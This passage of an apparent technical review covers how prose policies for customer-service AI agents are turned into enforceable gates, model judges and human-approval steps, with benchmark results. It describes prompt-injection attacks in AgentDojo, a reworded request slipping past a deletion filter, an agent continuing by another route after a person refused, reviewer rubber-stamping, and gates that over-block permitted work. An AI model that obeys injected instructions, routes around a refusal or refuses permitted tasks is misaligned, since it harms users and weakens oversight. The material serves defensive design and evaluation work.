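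The proof does not cover the translation from prose into Lean, which a language model drafted and people corrected. It assumes that the recorded facts are accurate and that every relevant call passes through the gate. FORGE's guarantee depends on the same assumptions.

| Target | What a rule can depend on | What can be checked in advance | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | The current request and the facts supplied with it | Names and types; whether two policies permit the same requests | No memory of earlier calls |
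| Dogwood | Also earlier events in the same session | As in Cedar, but without formal analysis of temporal conditions | A new session resets the memory |
| Datalog (FORGE) | Chains of influence between events | Contradictory or redundant rules, though not always completely | Blocks harmless actions that follow sensitive reading |
| Generated code (ToolGuard) | Anything a program can compute | Whatever the tests cover | The tests can share the code's mistakes |
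| Lean (LeanGuard) | Current data and earlier events | Proof that the gate follows the policy language's definition | Few people can review the rules |

Cedar is a reasonable default for a company, since nearly all the enforceable rules in Hong and colleagues' study needed only simple measures. The company can use one of the other targets for the few rules that Cedar can't express.

### FORGE and LeanGuard on τ²-Bench

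Researchers have tested several of these systems on τ²-Bench, in which an agent serves the customers of an airline, an online shop or a telecom company. The agent receives the company's policy in prose, along with tools that read and change a database, and another language model plays the customer. The benchmark scores a run mainly by whether the database ends up in the right state, so a run can succeed even if the agent broke a rule on the way, for example by changing an order before the customer had agreed.

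Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE with three models. With FORGE, the average share of successful runs rose from 74.7 to 81.5 percent on the 50 airline tasks and from 86.3 to 87.4 percent on the 114 retail tasks. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did slightly worse on the airline tasks with FORGE.

FORGE was also tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the material an agent reads. FORGE's rules on the origin of data lowered the share of successful attacks from 14.1 to 0.9 percent, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed also fell, from 83.7 to 62.5 percent.

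Sankar and colleagues ran five small and medium-sized Qwen models on τ²-Bench. Without LeanGuard, the agents carried out at least 33 state-changing calls that the Lean rules forbid, and with it they carried out none. The zero follows from the design, as with Hong and colleagues' guardrails. As a more independent measure, a model judge compared the runs with the original prose policy. It flagged 9.7 percent of runs without LeanGuard and 6.5 percent with it. Some of the remaining flags were the judge's errors, and others concerned requirements that the Lean rules don't cover.

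Task success depended partly on the gate's feedback to the agent. The success rate was 72.7 percent without LeanGuard and 68.9 percent when the gate reported only that it had not executed a call. When the feedback also included the broken rule and a hint, the rate was 70.9 percent, which is not significantly different from the rate without LeanGuard.

### Defects in compiled rules

NOMOS, which Yu and colleagues at the company Corners presented in October 2026, compiles a prose policy into a gate in four passes:

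1. PARSE splits the policy into clauses.
2. EXTRACT uses a language model to turn the clauses into candidate rules.
3. RESOLVE checks each candidate with ordinary code and repairs or rejects the defective ones.
4. MATERIALIZE writes out the surviving rules with their source sentences, along with a report of every repair and rejection.

In EXTRACT, the model can only complete the phrase "block when" with a condition from a fixed list and choose the tools that the rule covers. In earlier versions without the list, some rules blocked the case that the policy permitted. People have to write the list in advance, along with code to evaluate each condition. There are 34 conditions for the three τ²-Bench domains. NOMOS runs the extraction five times and keeps the rules that a majority of the runs produced.

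Many candidates were still unusable. For example, the retail policy tells the agent to authenticate the customer at the beginning of the conversation, and the model turned this into a rule that blocks every tool until the agent has done so. But the agent can only authenticate a customer by using one of two tools, which find the customer by email or by name and zip code. The rule blocked these too, so the agent could never have authenticated anyone and every tool would have stayed blocked. RESOLVE exempted the two tools and kept the rule for the others.

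| Defect | Airline (79 candidates) | Retail (53 candidates) |
|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the tool that would satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| The rule requires confirmation for merely reading data | 5 | 0 |
| The rule needs an argument that the tool doesn't have | 8 | 1 |
| No tool in the domain can ever satisfy the rule | 5 | 0 |
| The rule covers "all tools" and can't be narrowed down | 11 | 2 |
| Total | 29 (36.7%) | 7 (13.2%) |

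The candidates come from all five runs, so a recurring mistake can count several times. NOMOS then merged duplicates and dropped candidates without a majority, which left ten airline rules and five retail rules.

Yu and colleagues also compiled a separate set of candidates with all the checks switched off. Of the resulting rules, 8 of 14 for the airline and 3 of 5 for retail could never have worked. A stronger, frontier model still extracted a rule that required authentication for all 14 airline tools, although the airline has no authentication tool. That rule would have stopped the agent from using any tool, but the gate's own check removed it during loading.

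RESOLVE looks for deadlocks one rule at a time, so it can miss two rules that each block the tool the other requires. It also can't detect a rule that works but has the wrong meaning.

### Replaying rules over recorded traces

Yu and colleagues look for rules with the wrong meaning by replaying them over traces of an agent that ran without a gate. For each rule and tool, they count how many calls in successful runs the rule would have blocked. A rule that blocks at least 90 percent of these calls is probably wrong. The replay needs no new test cases or language model.

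The method caught a serious mistake in the telecom domain. The policy tells the agent to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. NOMOS had compiled this into a ban on sending the request while a bill is overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one. In the replay, the rule blocked 47 of 49 payment requests. The same rule blocked none of the 44 calls to another tool, which restores a customer's phone line. Yu and colleagues concluded that an engineer should repair the combination of rule and tool instead of deleting the whole rule.

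A replay is limited because a call in a successful run may still have broken the policy, and the recorded agent can't react to a block as a live agent would. The 90 percent threshold also misses rules that are wrong only some of the time.

The basic-economy rule is one of these. NOMOS compiled the sentence into the same overly broad ban as in the Cedar example above, and no check flagged it. Yu and colleagues found at least four false blocks in a sample of its refusals, all on cabin upgrades that the airline's policy allows. Their hand-written reference rules contained the same mistake, so comparing the two sets of rules could not reveal it. They found the false blocks only after a model judge reviewed the refusals against the full policy. An engineer should therefore read some of the blocked calls next to the policy, even if the overall numbers look good.

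### Violations and task success with NOMOS

Yu and colleagues tested the gate on τ²-Bench with Gemma 4 26B, a fairly small open model. The violation rate is the share of executed state-changing calls that break a rule in the hand-written reference set, which they kept separate from the compiled rules.

| | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Retail, no gate | Retail, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-changing calls | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
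| Violations | 234 | 3 | 188 | 40 |
| Violation rate | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Successful runs | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| All repeated runs of a task successful | 20.0% (of 5 runs) | 32.0% | 24.6% (of 4 runs) | 22.8% |

The drop in violations is large in both domains, but its size depends on how one reads the policy, which requires the customer's explicit confirmation before any change. The reference rules require a new "yes" for each change. If one "yes" may cover several changes that the agent has announced together, the violation rates without the gate are only 36.8 percent for the airline and 13.6 percent for retail. With the gate, they are 2.6 and 5.3 percent.

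The LeanGuard study's figures show the same dependence. Sankar and colleagues found at least 33 forbidden state-changing calls in 1,390 unguarded runs, far fewer than Yu and colleagues found on the same benchmark. The two teams used different models and encoded the policies differently. A company comparing two products by their violation rates should first ask which rules the vendors counted.

Of the 40 remaining retail violations, 21 broke one of two clauses for which NOMOS had produced no rule. One clause limits where the agent may send a refund, and the other forbids exchanging an item for itself. A gate can't enforce a clause the compiler missed, so the advice to look first for clauses without a rule applies here too.

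The gate's effect on task success is less clear. On airline tasks, the 8.4-point gain for single runs was not statistically significant, but the gains were significant when success meant completing the same task two, three or four times in a row. The small losses on retail tasks were not significant. But 52 of the 239 successful retail runs without the gate contained a violation, compared with 11 of 229 with it.

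The airline gain may also be weak evidence of usefulness, because an agent can complete many airline tasks without changing anything. Yu and colleagues repeated the test with another model, Llama 3.3 70B, and its success rate rose from 22.8 to 46.8 percent with the gate. Yet it made only 28 state-changing calls in 250 runs. At least 89 of its 117 successful runs therefore changed nothing, evidently because many of the customers ask for something the agent should refuse.

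The gate's downside is clearer on AgentDojo. AgentDojo has no policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote a one-page policy for each of its four settings. The main rule was that the agent could act only on recipients, links and files that the user had named. For payments, it could also use recipients from the transaction history.

| Setting | Successful attacks, no gate | Successful attacks, gate | Ordinary tasks completed, no gate | Ordinary tasks completed, gate |
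|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Office work | 7.3% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| Slack messaging | 70.5% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |

In the Slack setting, users ask for things like a summary of an article that a colleague has posted. The agent then has to open a link that the user never named, and an attacker's hidden instruction would make it do the same. The rule applies equally to both cases, so it makes the agent nearly useless. In banking, users usually name the recipient or have paid them before, so the rule limits the agent much less.

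Even there, the figure of zero successful attacks slightly overstates the protection. In 8 of 288 attacked banking runs, the agent sent the injected payment to someone already in the transaction history, which the rule allows. The benchmark did not count these as successful attacks because the money did not go to the attacker.

Corners has published the compiled rules and the results but not the compiler, so others can inspect the rules but can't repeat the compilation.

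### Approving the meaning before writing the policy

A compiler can't tell whether a rule means the right thing, so AutoCedar, a system by Vatsa and colleagues, has a reviewer approve the meaning first. It breaks the requirements into small conditions and shows the reviewer each one in plain English next to its source sentence. It then uses the approved conditions to calculate which requests the policy must allow and which it must deny. A language model then writes the Cedar policy, and the symbolic compiler checks it against these limits. If the check fails, the model receives a counterexample and an instruction to tighten or loosen the policy.

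In their example, a musician wants to let her band download her new album. A simple encoding gives each user a role and lets anyone whose role is "band member" download it. Members of every other band on the site could then download the album too. Cedar's tools would accept this encoding, so the reviewer has to catch the mistake when approving the vocabulary.

Vatsa and colleagues tested AutoCedar on 200 requirements, each with a correct reference policy. They counted a policy as correct only if it permitted exactly the same requests as the reference policy. AutoCedar succeeded in 178 cases (89.0 percent), while the same model succeeded in 132 (66.0 percent) when it wrote the policy directly.

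Three of the other 22 runs did not finish. The remaining 19 produced policies that passed every check but were wrong because the approved limits were wrong. In 17 of those, the limits required the policy to allow something the reference denies, which is usually the more dangerous kind of error in access control.

A language model wrote the test requirements from structured specifications, so they were more explicit than most real policies. Vatsa and colleagues have not yet tested the system with human reviewers. A policy owner who knows the business might catch more of the wrong limits than a model does, or might approve them out of habit after reviewing dozens of conditions.

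### Coverage or over-blocking

A gate can enforce much of a policy and still be unusable. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) used Gemini 3 Pro to translate the medical policy from Hong and colleagues' study into Cedar, and checked the drafts with Cedar's tools and a model judge. They also added rules transcribed from the code of that study's medical tools. They then replayed recorded runs of the medical agent and counted those in which the rules would have blocked at least one tool call.

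The Cedar rules blocked between 94 and 100 percent of the runs in which the agent tried to write data, depending on the setup. In one setup, the agent did ordinary tasks under Hong and colleagues' guardrails and broke none of the rules those guardrails enforce, but the Cedar rules still blocked 85 of the 86 runs in which it tried to write data.

Mondl and colleagues attribute the high rates to their rules covering more of the policy than the hand-written guardrails do. This could be partly true, since the agent may have broken rules that the guardrails left out. But they did not measure whether the agent could still do its work, and a rule that forbids all writing would have blocked all of these runs. A hospital whose agent can read records but almost never add to them would probably switch the gate off. They also warn that overly narrow policies have this effect.

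The two rules that fired most often, at 416 times each, suggest that the replay exaggerates the problem. One requires the agent to restate the patient's identity before writing, and the other requires confirmation. A recorded agent can't respond to such a block, but a live agent could ask for confirmation and try again.

Separating coverage from over-blocking would require a clinician to judge which of the blocked writes were correct. A live test, like the one Hong and colleagues ran with their narrower guardrails, would also show whether the agent can still complete its tasks.

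## Using model judges and human approval for the remaining rules

Code can check which cabin a ticket is for, but it can't reliably determine whether a customer agreed to pay for an upgrade or only asked about the price. People express consent in too many ways for a list of phrases to cover. A bank has the same problem if its assistant must not give investment advice. A filter for the word "recommend" would block "I can't recommend a fund" but allow "most people your age buy this one".

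A company can check rules like these with a model judge, a person, or both. A model judge takes seconds and costs about a cent per task, but it makes mistakes. A person may understand the situation better but has little time and may start approving requests without reading them.

### Writing a judge's instructions

Most judges are ordinary language models with written instructions. These should state the rule, define its vague terms, give examples on both sides of the line and fix the form of the answer. An airline's instructions for selling travel insurance might contain:

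| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Rule | The agent may add insurance to a booking only if the customer has agreed to buy it |
| Definition | "Agreed" means that the customer accepted the insurance in their own words after the agent stated the price |
| Compliant example | The agent says insurance costs 30 dollars per passenger, and the customer replies "fine, add it" |
| Violating example | The agent lists flights, bags and insurance in one message, and the customer replies "the 9 am flight is good" |
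| Evidence | Only the customer's messages and tool results count, not the agent's summary of them |
| Output | A verdict (met, not met or unclear), the customer's exact words, and a one-sentence reason |

The fixed output lets ordinary code act on the verdict. The code can execute the call if the verdict is "met", return it to the agent if it is "not met", and refer it to a person if it is "unclear". It can also check that the quoted words appear in the customer's messages. Cases that the policy owner has already decided make good examples because they tend to be borderline. Rewriting the instructions can change verdicts, so it needs the same approval as changing a gate.

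### An early result: Policy-as-Prompt

*Policy-as-Prompt*, by Kholkar and Ahuja of the data-storage company Pure Storage, describes a system that writes such instructions automatically. They tested it on two of the company's internal applications, one for human resources and one for security operations.

A model reads an application's design documents and picks out the sentences that set security rules. It sorts them into acceptable and unacceptable inputs and outputs, and another model checks the result. The system adds examples from the documents and writes instructions for two judges, one for what users send and one for what the application returns. Each judge labels a text as inside or outside the permitted domain and gives a short reason. Code then allows the text, blocks it or raises an alert. In a human-resources application, for example, the system should allow "Update my address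 on Workday" but block a message that contains the street address itself. Security engineers review the instructions before anyone uses them.

Extraction worked less well. The best model, OpenAI's o1, found 53.3 percent of the requirements in the engineers' own policy for the human-resources application and 19.4 percent for the security application. None of the other three models exceeded 18 percent. A judge can't enforce a requirement that is missing from its instructions, so the engineers would have to catch the missing ones in their review.

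Kholkar and Ahuja then tested the judges on 100 inputs and 100 outputs per application. GPT-4o labelled 68 to 73 percent correctly, and a small Qwen model 59 to 66 percent. An even smaller Gemma model labelled only 32 to 42 percent correctly, which is worse than random guessing between the two possible labels.

Accuracy alone doesn't show how many bad requests a judge stops, because it counts missed violations and false blocks together. The figures therefore don't support their claim that a judge about this accurate stops many bad requests before they reach the agent and so is "highly effective as a first-line defense".

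Suppose a judge is right 70 percent of the time on both good and bad requests, and 20 of 1,000 requests break the policy. It would block 14 of those 20, along with 294 legitimate requests. Most offices would soon switch it off. Kholkar and Ahuja describe the guardrail as "default-deny", but it lets through any bad request that the judge mislabels as acceptable. They expect people to review ambiguous cases, but the judge has no label for "unsure".

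All of these models are old, and a current one would probably score better. Later systems also give the judge more to work with.

### Reading the conversation before a tool call

Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) built *PolicyGuard*, which is unrelated to Fujitsu's system of the same name for checking confidentiality agreements. When a customer-service agent proposes a call that changes data, PolicyGuard's judge receives the call, the full policy, the conversation with its tool results, and a checklist for the tool being called. It marks each requirement as met or not met, then passes or blocks the call. If it blocks the call, it sends the agent one to three sentences explaining what is missing.

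Kang and colleagues found that 29 of the 43 requirements in τ²-Bench's airline policy depend on the conversation or on an earlier lookup. Fixed code can still handle some of these, so the result doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding by Hong and colleagues that code could enforce 42 of 51 airline rules. By the labels in the *PolicyGuard* paper, ten of the 29 need only a lookup, which a gate can make itself. The other 19 depend on the conversation, and code can handle some of those too, for example by asking the customer to confirm.

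The table shows the share of the 50 airline tasks that succeeded in all four runs, with the same model as agent and judge. ToolGuard is the system that generates ordinary code for each tool.

| Model | No guardrail | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

Most of the gain came from the 24 tasks in which the agent should refuse. With PolicyGuard, all three models succeeded at all of them in all four runs. On the 26 tasks that require a change, the judge made no significant difference, whereas ToolGuard blocked many legitimate changes.

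The judge needed the conversation in its input. When the researchers removed it from a simpler version without the checklist, the judge approved no changes in 104 runs that required one. A separate judge also helped more than having the agent check its own calls. GPT-5.4 reached only 50 percent when it did this against the same policy and checklist.

The judge still made mistakes, some too lenient and some too strict. It accepted an agent's claim that a gift card covered a fare difference, and only the booking system's check stopped the payment. With Gemini, it once rejected a reply in which the customer clearly confirmed both the changes and the payment, on the grounds that the customer had not answered with the single word "yes".

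In τ²-Bench's retail and telecom domains, PolicyGuard added only about one percentage point. Telecom support is largely diagnosing a fault and guiding customers through settings on their own phones, so an agent can skip a required step without making any call that the judge would see. In a later paper, *PolicyGuide* (2026), the same researchers had the judge follow a map of the whole procedure and advise the agent after each customer message. The share of telecom tasks that succeeded in all four runs rose from 19 to 61 percent. But PolicyGuide intercepts only the first premature change after each customer message, so a company would still need a gate to stop an agent that immediately repeats the call.

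### Training a judge on executed tool calls

*AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-14B, as a judge, using simulated business applications that could be reset after each call. A language model wrote requests, some meant to provoke a violation, and an agent that didn't know the policy proposed a tool call. The system executed the call and recorded the result, and another model labeled the call as compliant or violating. The researchers kept only cases that an executable check could also decide. They repeated the process for ten rounds and saved successful attack strategies for later use.

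In every violating test case, the agent misuses a tool it is allowed to use, for instance by transferring more than a set limit, so the judge has to examine the arguments and the data. The main test had 535 runs with a violating request and 535 with a legitimate one.

| Set-up | Violating runs not stopped | Legitimate runs refused |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without the policy | 98.5% | 0% |
| Agent with the policy in its instructions | 14.8% | 8.8% |
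| Untrained Qwen3-14B as judge | 19.6% | 3.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 10.5% | 5.2% |
| Trained Qwen3-14B as judge | 8.2% | 7.5% |

Training cut the judge's missed violations by more than half but doubled how often it blocked legitimate runs. The trained judge's rate of missed violations was about two percentage points lower than that of Claude Haiku 4.5, an inexpensive general model, but its rate of blocking legitimate runs was about two points higher. On 304 runs from other groups of simulated applications, the trained judge did better than Haiku on both measures.

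These results are weak evidence of how well the judge would apply rules on consent or advice, because an executable check could decide every test case. A gate with that check would have made no mistakes on these cases. Shang and colleagues did not compare the judge with such a gate, and suggest using the judge for policies that nobody has yet turned into code. The judge also transferred poorly to VIOLA, a benchmark of several agents working together, where it missed 18.8 percent of the violating runs and blocked something in 12 of the 18 compliant ones.

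### Combining questions, a Boolean rule and code

JevAct, the system in *Think Before You Act: Decision Gate for LLM Agents* (2026), divides the judgment into small pieces. Before deployment, a language model turns the policy into yes/no questions for each tool, a Boolean rule that combines the answers, and code that computes facts such as the hours since booking. Simplified, the rule for cancelling a flight is:

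allowed = no flight flown ∧ customer asked to cancel ∧ customer confirmed ∧ (booked within 24 hours ∨ airline cancelled ∨ business class ∨ insurance covers the reason)

When the agent proposes a cancellation, the code checks the tool results for violations, and a model called Kev answers the questions. Kev returns a probability for each answer without writing any text. JevAct counts an answer as "no" only if Kev gives "yes" a probability of 5 percent or less, so an uncertain answer doesn't count against the cancellation. If the code finds a violation or the rule is not satisfied, the agent gets feedback and can try again.

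In a small test with GPT-4.1 on the airline tasks, the success rate was 50 percent without the gate, 57 percent with the questions alone, 68 percent with the code alone and 72 percent with both. Each figure comes from a single run per task, so small differences are unreliable, but the code evidently contributed more than the judge. A control that sent every change back once, without checking anything, didn't help GPT-4.1, but it helped another agent, gpt-oss-120b, as much as the full gate did, so some of the benefit attributed to judges may come from giving the agent a second try.

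Kev also missed most of the incorrect calls. Among 260 labelled calls, its answers flagged 32 of the 101 incorrect ones and 2 of the 159 correct ones. Of the incorrect calls, 42 broke none of the rules the questions check, because the questions cover the airline's policy and not everything the customer wanted. After two objections to a change, JevAct executes the agent's next proposal unchecked. A company that wants enforcement should deny the call at that point or ask a person.

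### Accuracy, delay and cost

The four systems' success measures differ, so readers can't use the table to rank them. It shows what a company would pay for and how much depends on the choice of judge.

| System | Main result | Delay | Cost of judging | With another judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy-as-Prompt | 68–73% of texts labelled correctly | Not reported | Not reported | 32–66% with two small models |
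| PolicyGuard (GPT-5.4) | Airline tasks successful in all four runs: 46% → 58% | 7.9 seconds per passed call (median) | About 1.1 cents per run | 52% and 2.6 seconds with GPT-5.4-mini |
| AgentPolicyForge | Violating runs not stopped: 14.8% → 8.2% | Not reported | Not reported | 10–33% with judges not trained on its data |
| JevAct (GPT-4.1 agent) | Successful airline runs: 52% → 65% | 2.7 seconds of processor time per request | About 0.2 cents per task | 63–72% with seven judges in a separate test |

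A cent per run is rarely a problem, but the delay can be. PolicyGuard added an average of 45 seconds per task with Gemini 2.5 Pro, including the extra conversation after a block. That might be acceptable for an email but not for a phone call.

JevAct depended least on the judge, perhaps because code handles much of the checking and each question is narrow. Long policies, conversations and tool results still caused problems for a smaller version of Kev, which caught 2 of 32 bad calls. The larger version caught 11.

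### Should the policy stay in natural language?

Some researchers think the judge's main advantage is that it can work from rules written in prose. Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) argue in *Think Before You Act — A Neurocognitive Governance Model for Autonomous AI Agents* that an agent which reasons about a rule's purpose can apply it to situations the rule's author didn't foresee, as a good employee would. In their system, the agent itself consults the written rules before each consequential action and decides whether to proceed, correct itself or ask a person. The agent decided correctly in 38 of 40 runs in a supply-chain application, with an average delay of 0.65 seconds.

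The example of foresight is weak, however. The agent declined to contact an unverified supplier, but a written rule already limited it to suppliers in a register, and a gate could have looked the name up. In another scenario, the agent had to get approval for a $45,000 order because it exceeded the $10,000 limit. The agent got this wrong in one of ten runs, an error that a numerical comparison would have avoided.

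A better argument for giving the judge the original policy is that encoding can drop or distort rules. PolicyGuard's generated checklist omitted the ban on changing cabins after a flight has departed, and gave some passengers three free bags instead of four. A judge that also has the original policy can catch such errors. When the judge had only the checklist, success on tasks that require a change fell from 44 to 29 percent. The overly broad ban on changing basic-economy tickets, described in the previous section, was also found only when a model judge compared the blocked calls with the full policy.

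The main objection to model judges is that they give no guarantee, and even rewording a policy without changing its meaning can change their verdicts. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, gave four inexpensive judges the same records of agents' actions with differently worded policies that three annotators had confirmed meant the same. Rewording changed up to 9.1 percent of verdicts beyond the changes that occurred when the researchers repeated a prompt. Moving the exceptions out of the rules into a section at the top was the most disruptive edit for three of the four judges. Between 18 and 43 percent of the changed verdicts concerned clear cases.

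The judges did follow the policy's content. When Weng and colleagues made the policy more lenient, between 32 and 71 percent of verdicts changed, nearly all in the expected direction. A stronger model, GPT-5.6-sol, changed its verdicts no more after rewording than after a simple rerun, so part of this problem may disappear with better judges. But reruns alone can also change a judge's verdicts. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), a judge that compared pairs of answers changed 21.2 percent of its individual outcomes when rerun on identical inputs. Compliance verdicts may vary less, because that test deliberately paired two closely matched models.

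Bandara and colleagues concede that their agent's decisions vary, and recommend adding deterministic enforcement where a company needs certainty. The two sides therefore disagree less than they appear to. Code works well for a rule that depends on a fact in a database, because it gives the same answer every time and the company can correct an encoding error once for all cases. When a rule depends on what a customer meant, code has nothing reliable to check, and an imperfect model judge is better than a list of phrases. Many rules depend on both kinds of fact, so an engineer should split them as JevAct does and use the judge only for the question about meaning.

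### When to ask a person

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage a mistake would do. An agent needs approval to delete customer records but not to draft a reply. Bandara and colleagues also have the agent escalate when it is uncertain whether a rule permits the action.

They would escalate forbidden actions too, which is risky because a busy manager might approve something that the policy doesn't let her approve. It is safer to deny such actions outright unless the policy names someone who can grant exceptions.

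The agent shouldn't decide whether to ask for human approval. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026) describes IBM's CUGA system, in which software scans the agent's code for sensitive tools and pauses before running it. In a demonstration, a filter blocked a request to delete every contact in a customer database. The researchers then simulated a reworded request that got past the filter. The agent wrote code to delete a database, but the software paused until a person had decided whether to run it. The researchers did not measure how well people make such decisions.

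A judge can also select cases for review, but false alarms can take up much of a reviewer's time. The trained judge in AgentPolicyForge can block a call or mark it for verification or modification. In the main test, it did one of these for 97 percent of violating calls and 5 percent of compliant ones. At that rate, an agent that makes 2,000 compliant calls a day would generate about 100 unnecessary review requests. If each took five minutes, one reviewer would need more than a working day to handle them.

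### What the approver has to see

Approval gives little protection if the approver can't tell what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that approval requests that showed a command instead of its effect contributed to 31 of them. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains.

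Bandara and colleagues include the intended action, the rule that triggered the request and the agent's reasoning in each approval request. The approver shouldn't rely mainly on that reasoning, because an agent that has misread a record can still give a convincing explanation. Code should fetch the important facts from the company's systems. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests also showing whether the action can be reversed.

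A useful approval request might read: "Delete 214 customer records with no activity since 2021. Deleting more than 100 requires your approval. Three of these customers have unpaid invoices. The backup lasts 30 days." The approver can see at once that she should ask about the three invoices.

She also needs to know what a refusal does. One practitioner in that study refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit. A refusal should therefore block the outcome, in this case the deletion of those records, whichever tool the agent tries next.

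### How too many requests weaken review

Most of the 15 systems reviewed in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) ask users to approve individual commands or calls. One session can produce hundreds of requests, and some users respond by approving everything in advance. Such automatic approval contributed to 80 of the 290 reports about files.

People who keep reviewing may also become less careful. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 11,429 reviews of AI agents' code by 400 reviewers on open-source projects over seven months. When the reviews are ordered by the reviewer's experience, the approval rate rises from 27.9 percent in the first tenth to 42.4 percent in the last. The rise between the first and second halves is smaller, from 30.1 to 36.8 percent. Comments on the code fell by 22 percent between the first and last tenths.

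Approvals may have risen because the agents improved, since their makers updated them during the study. But approvals rose more with a reviewer's own experience than with the date, and the approval rate for human-written code in the same projects fell. The drop in comments doesn't necessarily mean reviewers took less care, because a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has little to comment on. The study didn't directly measure the code's quality, so it is plausible but not proven that reviewers became less careful.

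Yu, Jia and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having someone else check long runs of approvals. A company could also test its approvers by occasionally inserting a harmless request that they should refuse. If they approve it, the company should reduce the number of requests before asking people to concentrate harder. It can group related actions into one plan for approval, but the approver must see any later change to the plan. It shouldn't treat a long record of approvals as a reason to stop asking, since *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue instead of trust.

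### An order of use

The design-patterns paper recommends first applying rules that deny actions, then rules that allow low-risk actions, and sending the remaining actions to a person. A model judge fits between the coded rules and the person. The coded rules run first because they are fast and consistent, and because they leave fewer cases for the judge to get wrong. The judge then handles questions of meaning, and a person receives the cases that are unclear or too consequential to leave to a model.

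Suppose an airline's agent wants to send a customer a $200 voucher for a cancelled flight. Code checks that the airline did cancel the flight, that the customer is eligible and that the amount matches the number of passengers. If any check fails, the gate refuses the voucher, and the judge can't reverse that. The judge then decides whether the customer asked for compensation, because the policy forbids the agent from offering it unprompted. If the answer is "unclear", or if the judge doesn't respond, the voucher waits for an employee, who sees the customer's words and the flight record. The airline may also want an employee to approve every voucher above a certain amount, even when the code and the judge both pass it.

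## Deriving test cases and checking that they catch violations

After a company sets up its gates, model judges and approvals, it needs test cases to check whether the agent follows the rules. The structured rules are a good starting point because each already specifies an action, its conditions and its exceptions. But the tests can be faulty too, and a suite that mentions every rule may still pass an agent that breaks several of them.

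### One rule, several tests

JevAct turned the airline cancellation rule in τ²-Bench into a formula. The rule allows a cancellation if the booking was made in the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or insurance covers the reason. One test can't cover this rule, since an agent could handle recent bookings correctly and still ignore the insurance terms.

Quan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgenTest*, present a system that splits such rules into separate situations. Each of the four grounds, C₁ to C₄, gives one situation in which the agent may cancel. The agent must refuse only if all four fail:

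¬C₁ ∧ ¬C₂ ∧ ¬C₃ ∧ ¬C₄

If a tester only makes sure the booking is older than 24 hours, the ticket might happen to be business class, and then the agent would be right to cancel it. The insurance condition can fail in two ways, because the customer may have no insurance or a policy that doesn't cover the reason for cancelling. The rule therefore gives four permitted situations and two prohibited ones.

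AgenTest writes each situation in the "Given–When–Then" form that software testers use. For example: given a booking from the last 24 hours, when the customer asks to cancel, then the agent may cancel. A fuller set of tests also covers limits, missing facts and persistent customers:

| Test | Situation | The agent passes if it |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | Economy ticket booked three hours ago | Cancels |
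| Violating | Economy ticket booked three days ago, no insurance, flight on schedule | Refuses |
| Boundary | The same ticket, booked 23 hours 59 minutes ago and then 24 hours 1 minute ago | Cancels the newer booking and refuses the older one |
| Exception | Three-day-old economy ticket; the customer is ill and has insurance that covers illness | Cancels |
| Missing information | The same insured customer gives no reason | Asks for the reason before deciding |
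| Pressure | The violating case, but the customer insists that a supervisor has approved the refund | Refuses |

AgenTest doesn't count an agent's refusal of a permitted cancellation as a violation, because "may" creates no duty. A company should usually count such refusals as failures, because otherwise an agent that refuses every request would do well on the suite.

The facts each test assumes must be in the agent's test database. AgenTest translates each condition into a table, a field and a value, then searches for a matching booking or changes an existing one to fit. Before the test, AgenTest replays a compliant sequence of tool calls to make sure the agent could pass. A language model then plays the customer.

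*EDGEGEN* (Abichandani, Chong and colleagues, 2026), a project at the software company SAP, handles refusals with similar care. It combines up to five rules in one request, discards combinations that can't occur, and then checks that the database supports the expected refusal. In one example, a customer wants to exchange a delivered water bottle for a hoodie, which the shop's policy forbids. If the database listed no such bottle, the agent could refuse for the wrong reason and still pass. Example prompts like those P2T generates are therefore not enough to test rules that depend on records.

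### Choosing values

A rule about amounts or dates covers more cases than anyone can test. *Equivalence partitioning* divides the cases into groups so that the rule should treat all cases in a group alike, and the tester picks one or a few from each. *Boundary value analysis* adds cases at the rule's limit and just to either side of it, where mistakes such as writing "more than" instead of "at least" show up.

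RAFT, Xue and colleagues' system for turning regulations into test cases, uses both techniques. One of its rules, from the New York Stock Exchange, defines a block trade as at least 10,000 shares or stock with a market value of at least $200,000. Trades fall into four groups, depending on whether they meet only the share minimum, only the value minimum, both or neither.

Either limit alone can make a trade a block, so a tester has to choose the share price carefully. At $10 a share, 9,999 shares are worth $99,990 and don't make a block, while 10,000 shares do. At $30 a share, 9,999 shares are worth $299,970 and already count as a block because of their value. To test the value limit, the tester could use a price of $50 a share, where 3,999 shares fall just short and 4,000 reach exactly $200,000.

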